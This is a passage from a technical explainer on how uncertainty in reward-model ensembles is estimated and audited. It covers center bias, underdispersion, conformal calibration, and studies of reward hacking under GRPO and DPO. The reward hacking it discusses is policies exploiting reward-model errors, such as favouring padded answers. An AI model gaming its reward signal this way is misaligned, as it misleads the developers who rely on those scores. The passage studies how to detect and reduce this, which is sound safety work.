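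For linear heads on one frozen model, averaging the weights gives exactly the same score as averaging the heads' scores. For full networks, the two scores are similar if the score changes almost linearly between the fine-tuned weights. To that extent, averaging weights, like averaging scores, keeps the errors that all the runs share. Weight averaging also can't gain the diversity of pretraining ensembles, because its members need common pretraining. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, quotes the paper's caveat that the method doesn't completely remove "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data."

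### Methods that change both

Training a reward model to output uncertainty estimates can also change its center. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) add a head that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for attributes such as helpfulness. Starting from the same existing reward model, they reached 92.9% on RewardBench with this head and 92.0% with an otherwise identical head that outputs only a score.

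That version draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the label R. On average this loss equals (μ − R)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 whatever the labels are, so training favors a narrow spread on every response, regardless of uncertainty. This version still had the most accurate center. A version trained by maximum likelihood, which has to fit σ to the data, reached only 91.7%.

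In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use held-out responses to calibrate their reward model's intervals. The model, UARM, predicts a set of quantiles for a response's rating and uses the median as the center. The quantiles divide the rating scale into bands, and the response's interval is the narrowest block of *k* neighboring bands. The researchers choose *k* so that the interval contains the actual rating for 90% of the held-out responses. If a new response comes from the same distribution as the held-out data, its interval contains its rating at least 90% of the time.

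This procedure sets the width by total error against the ratings, so it also widens the intervals when the center is wrong. It can't detect a bias that the raters share. The guarantee also doesn't cover responses from a policy that has moved away from the held-out data. Even without such a shift, the intervals could miss the rating of every response that contains a particular rare phrase and still reach 90% coverage overall.

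UARM uses the intervals in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and measures each reward against the group's mean and standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages a response. UARM multiplies each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + the response's noise variance).

The noise variance comes from the interval's width, and the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise. (The formula divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, which for a normal distribution gives twice the standard deviation.)

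In an example from the paper, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the mean score of the four answers is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 2 for the other three, reweighting changes these advantages to about −0.20 and +0.38. The advantages keep their signs because the weight is never negative and the mean stays the same. Reweighting therefore reduces the effect of a wrong center without correcting it, and training still encourages the padded answer and discourages the concise one.

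The paper's abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments don't train a policy. They measure how well each method predicts ratings on the half of the test set where it is most confident. UARM explained 54.3% of the variance on HelpSteer, 79.4% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Either a more accurate median or a better choice of the confident half would raise these figures, so they don't isolate the spread, even on ordinary responses.

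Another possible intervention is more caution during earlier training, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this increased reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. They tried three values of DPO's parameter β, with higher values keeping the model closer to its starting point. They then optimized each version on math problems against the mean of three small reward models. Their measure of reward hacking was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

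The low hacking total at the lowest β may be an artifact of how the measure is calculated. It divides the reward-model score and the true accuracy by their initial values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. At the lowest β, the difference fell as low as −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the initial accuracy was almost certainly zero, which left only a tiny constant in the denominator. Any later batch with a correct answer would then produce a huge negative difference and count as no hacking. The runs with a higher β also had a stronger KL penalty in the second stage. The paper reports no repeated seeds, and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

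The study also didn't use the spread as a penalty, so it can't show whether a wider spread would have helped. Its more useful result is that the most conservative of its three policies, the one with the highest β, looked safest by one measure of uncertainty and riskiest by another. From the lowest β to the highest, the average distance between the policy's responses and the center of the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the average disagreement between the reward models during the later optimization rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

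## Auditing the center and the spread separately

Developers auditing an ensemble need quality scores from outside it to measure center bias. They can measure underdispersion without outside scores, but they need retrained ensembles to do so.

### How to run an audit

Developers first fix a set of prompts and use them to sample responses at several levels of optimization, such as ordinary responses from the starting policy, winners of best-of-16 and best-of-256, and responses from several checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. They need several levels because an evaluator's errors can change with the kind of response. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges that graded web agents. The judges recognized 84 to 88% of the successful attempts in the shortest third, but only 18 to 48% in the longest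 third.

The outside scores can come from human raters or, in tasks such as mathematics, from an exact check. If raters can't score every response, developers should choose at random which ones they score. Ameur and colleagues combine such a random sample with a cheap prediction f of the rating for every response. If each response has a probability φ of getting a rating, the estimate of average quality is the average of

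f(y) + (rating − f(y))/φ for rated responses, and f(y) for the rest.

The correction term appears a fraction φ of the time and is divided by φ, so its average is rating − f(y). This cancels f, so the estimate is right on average even if f is badly wrong, as long as f wasn't fitted to that response's rating. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting a judge with error rates measured only once gave success rates that were off by up to 0.245 and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions. Random auditing kept the largest bias below 0.003.

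The center and the outside score also have to be on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab subtract each reward model's mean score and divide by its standard deviation, using responses set aside for this. If a one-point difference in score reflects a larger difference in quality in some parts of the scale than in others, developers can instead fit an increasing curve from score to outside quality. They should fit it once, on the starting policy's responses, because refitting it at every level of optimization would absorb the center bias that the audit is meant to detect. To remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt, they can take each member's score and the outside score and subtract that score's average over a few ordinary responses to the prompt.

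The signed error is the center minus the outside score. For responses that the ensemble itself selected, the average signed error includes the optimizer's curse, so developers should rescore the same responses with several new ensembles, each trained on fresh comparisons. For each response, the average signed error of the new ensembles estimates the center bias b, and the variance of their centers estimates Var(m), which developers can compare with the reported s². Retraining on the old comparisons with new seeds is not enough. Splitting the existing data gives fresh but smaller samples, so the centers will vary more than those of a model trained on all the data.

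### An invented example

In a hypothetical audit of best-of-256 winners, the signed errors under freshly trained ensembles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the reported spread is 0.3 for every response. An interval of two spreads on either side of the center contains the true reward if the error lies between −0.6 and 0.6, which happens only 36% of the time.

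| Change | Average error | Spread | Coverage of two-spread intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 36% |
| Double the spread | 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Subtract 0.8 from the center | 0 | 0.3 | 68% |
| Both | 0 | 0.6 | 95% |

The average squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00, and 64% of it comes from the center's average error. A spread of 0.89 around the uncorrected center also gives 95% coverage, so an audit that reports only coverage could pass a model whose scores are 0.8 points too high on average.

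None of the changes in the table affects which response is selected, because each applies equally to every response. To improve selection, developers have to find which responses have the largest errors, for example by relating the signed errors to length, language or the use of lists.

The standard deviation of 0.6 could arise in two ways that can't be distinguished from a single pooled sample of responses. In the first case, the center bias is 0.8 for every response and the centers vary by 0.6 between training runs, so the reported spread of 0.3 is half what it should be. In the second, the center bias varies between responses around a mean of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.52, and the centers vary by only 0.3 between runs. The total variance is still 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36, but the reported spread is correct and center bias accounts for 91% of the squared error. Retraining distinguishes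 the two cases, because the centers for any one response would vary between runs by about 0.6 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

Measuring the average error takes few ratings. With a standard deviation of 0.6, 50 rated responses give a standard error of 0.08, so an average error of 0.8 would be easy to detect. Detecting an average error of 0.1 would take about 200. Developers who check the results repeatedly and stop once they look decisive need a method designed for repeated checks. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after each of up to 3,000 attempts contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A method designed for repeated checks achieved 99.5%, with wider intervals. It assumes that the agent doesn't change, so each new policy checkpoint needs its own audit.

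### An audit of a cheap judge

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran a similar audit on a prompted judge. GPT-4.1 nano scored the answers of five policies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-5 supplied the outside scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted a curve from GPT-4.1 nano's scores to GPT-5's on one policy's answers, then tested whether the average error was still zero for the other policies. The error was still zero for a copy of the first policy, a larger model, and a version with a different system prompt, but the calibrated judge overrated the answers of a policy instructed to be unhelpful by 0.31 on average.

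The unhelpful policy's result shows that a calibration can fail on new responses even when the prompts stay the same. It doesn't measure overoptimization, because the policy was not optimized against the judge. An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately. Errors that GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 share would not show up.

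The study also shows what happens when only one of the two failures gets fixed, although its intervals are for a policy's average quality and not for single responses. With uncalibrated scores, the 95% intervals contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. Calibrating the center but treating the fitted curve as exact gave coverage of 15 to 52%, depending on the amount of data. Including the curve's own uncertainty, and correcting the small bias left by the fit, raised coverage to between 93 and 99%. (These figures leave out the unhelpful policy.)

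### Noise in the anchor

Human raters and stronger judges make errors too. Suppose the anchor's score is r* + η, where η averages zero and is independent of the ensemble's errors. The measured error of member j is then e_j − η. Every member's error changes by the same amount, so the disagreement between members stays the same while the center's error variance rises by Var(η). Afrin and Shihab point out that this anchor noise looks exactly like an error shared by all members.

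In the simulation, four members had a true center error variance of 0.625. The estimate was 0.871 when the noise in the anchor had a variance of 0.25, and 1.626 when it had a variance of 1. Anchor noise affects the average error less, because noise that averages zero doesn't shift it. In the invented example, an anchor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 would leave the average error at 0.8 but raise the measured standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.78. Even after developers had corrected both the center and the spread, their intervals would appear to cover 88% of cases instead of 95%.

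A second anchor can remove the noise from the variance. Write ē for the center's error after subtracting its average. Multiply the error measured with one anchor by the error measured with the other, and average over responses:

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true variance remains. In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

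The method fails if the anchors share the ensemble's errors. Suppose the center has an error variance of 0.72, of which 0.40 comes from a preference for length that both anchors fully share. That preference cancels out of both measured errors, so the estimated variance is only 0.32. A second anchor doesn't correct the average error either. If both anchors overrate the winners by 0.3 points, a center bias of 0.8 is measured as 0.5.

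Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate anchors, reward models built on Llama 3 and Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were the true reward plus independent noise, the scores would share only the true reward, and their correlation could not be negative. Unless the −0.21 is a chance result, these two models can't serve as independent anchors on open-ended prompts. The positive correlation on math doesn't prove independence, since a shared bias would also raise it.

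The anchors were also not much better than the models they were meant to check. On math prompts with at least one correct answer among the eight candidates, the two anchors ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, compared with 62% for an ensemble of older reward models. Anchors that work differently, such as an exact check and a human rating, are more likely to have independent errors. The errors of two language models may well be dependent. In the web-agent data that Ameur and colleagues cite, the judges' verdicts remained clearly dependent even among attempts of similar length with the same true outcome.

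### Audits of real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab audited a panel of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models generated the responses, and the Llama 3 reward model was the only anchor. The panel's effective size was 1.56 for one generator and 1.49 for the other. In best-of-32, the panel's score for the winner was too high by 0.80 and 0.69 points, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single DeBERTa model. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 points with the single model to 1.62 with the panel for the first generator, and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

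With a single anchor, the estimate of the panel's effective size could be too low. For the first generator, the estimated error variance was 1.09 for the panel's mean and about 1.70 for an average member. If the anchor's own noise accounted for 0.5 of each, the true values would be 0.59 and 1.20, and the panel would have 2.0 effective members. If the anchor shares errors with the panel, the estimate could instead be too high.

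The best-of-32 test on math problems avoided this problem by checking the final answers. It also separated the effect of the number of judges from the effect of which judges were used, by having all 31 possible panels drawn from the five reward models score the same candidates. Five judges overstated the winner's score less than the average single judge did, with a 95% interval of 0.080 to 0.139 points for the reduction. The 95% interval for the gain in correct answers was 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

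The researchers also compared the mean of the five judges' scores with five alternatives: the judge that did best on separate data, the minimum, an uncertainty penalty, weights chosen to minimize the error variance, and CARE, which models shared influences on the scores. Choosing answers by the mean gave a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems, and the alternatives gave between 9 and 13. None was clearly better than the mean, but the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. On overstatement, the best single judge was clearly worse than the mean, by 0.104 points. Only the variance-minimizing weights did better than the mean, and the difference of 0.018 points could be chance.

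Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn such an audit into a guarantee. They estimated the variance of the center's error from pairs of responses to the same prompt and added a margin for sampling error. With probability 97.5%, the true variance is at most

v̂ + 4 · √(log(1/0.025) / (2m)),

where m is the number of prompts and the factor 4 comes from the range of the scores. At m = 80 the margin is 0.61, while the estimates v̂ had a median of 0.017. The resulting limit on the winner's error was 2 points, the largest error possible on that scale. The guarantee was valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates.

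Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 prompts, and the limit for best-of-32 still wouldn't be useful, because the formula gives more than 2 points even with a variance of 0.034. A variance that small is compatible with an error of 2 points on one response in 120, and best-of-32 has a 24% chance of drawing at least one such response. Developers would need to know more about rare errors, for example by collecting ratings on the responses that best-of-32 selects.

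### Conformal prediction when the policy changes

Pan and colleagues calibrate their intervals with conformal prediction, which sets the width from past errors without assuming a normal distribution. In a simpler version, developers measure the absolute difference between the center and the outside score for each of 99 held-out responses, then use the 90th smallest difference as the half-width for every new response. If a new response comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval contains its outside score at least 90% of the time.

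In the invented example, a large held-out sample of winners would give a half-width of about 1.57, but the interval would still be centered 0.8 points too high.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantee to inputs from a different distribution. Each held-out error gets a weight proportional to the likelihood ratio, the input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The method weights the new input the same way and treats its unknown error as infinite. The half-width is the weighted 90th percentile of these errors. In a test on aircraft wing measurements with five input variables, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of cases after a shift. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the exact ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

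For a reward model, the guarantee requires that the outside score of a given response follows the same distribution before and after optimization. This is plausible if the weights depend on the full text and the raters don't change, but it can easily fail if developers compute the weights from the reward model's score alone. Landesberg and Narayan found that the same judge score corresponded to lower quality when the unhelpful policy wrote the response.

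The held-out data must also include every kind of response the new policy can produce. Reinforcement learning can break this condition, and reweighting the data cannot correct for errors on kinds of responses it doesn't contain.

Even when the held-out data cover everything in principle, they may contain too few relevant responses. Best-of-n is a clear example because its likelihood ratio is known. If a response outscores a share F of ordinary responses, selection makes it n·F^(n−1) times as likely. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is then a fraction (2n − 1)/n² of the held-out responses. That is 12% at n = 16 and 0.2% at n = 1,000, where 1,000 held-out responses have an effective sample size of about two. A typical winner then has a weight of around 500, and all the held-out responses together have a weight of roughly 1,000. About a third of the total weight therefore falls on the infinite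 error, which makes the 90% interval infinitely wide.

After reinforcement learning, developers have to calculate the ratio from the two policies' probabilities for whole responses, and small errors add up over hundreds of tokens. Landesberg and Narayan found effective sample sizes below 1% for the three policies that differed from the original. Even for the copy, where every ratio should have been one, the effective sample size was only 26%. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the resulting estimates ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Generating new responses and scoring them worked far better.

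Finally, the new response has to be independent of the held-out data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the new distribution must be fixed in advance, regardless of which data are drawn. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied the case where it does depend on the data, such as when a model fitted to measured proteins proposes new ones. They restored the guarantee by calculating, for each data point, how likely the design procedure would have been to propose it if that point had been left out of training. For an optimized policy, this could mean retraining the reward model and the policy for every held-out response.

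Developers can avoid this dependence by not using the held-out responses to train the reward model, optimize the policy or choose a checkpoint. The guarantee then holds for the finished policy if the other conditions are met. But if they use the intervals to adjust the penalty and train again, the next policy depends on the held-out data, so they need new data to calibrate the intervals for that policy.

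Recalibrating on the current policy's responses also removes the need for likelihood ratios. Pan and colleagues propose this online calibration as future work for their reward model. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) already recalibrates during training, but it uses conformal prediction to decide how many answers to sample for each problem, not to estimate reward error. A program can check the new samples because the problems have known solutions. For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, people must provide new ratings for each recalibration, and developers can use the same ratings to measure the center bias at that checkpoint.
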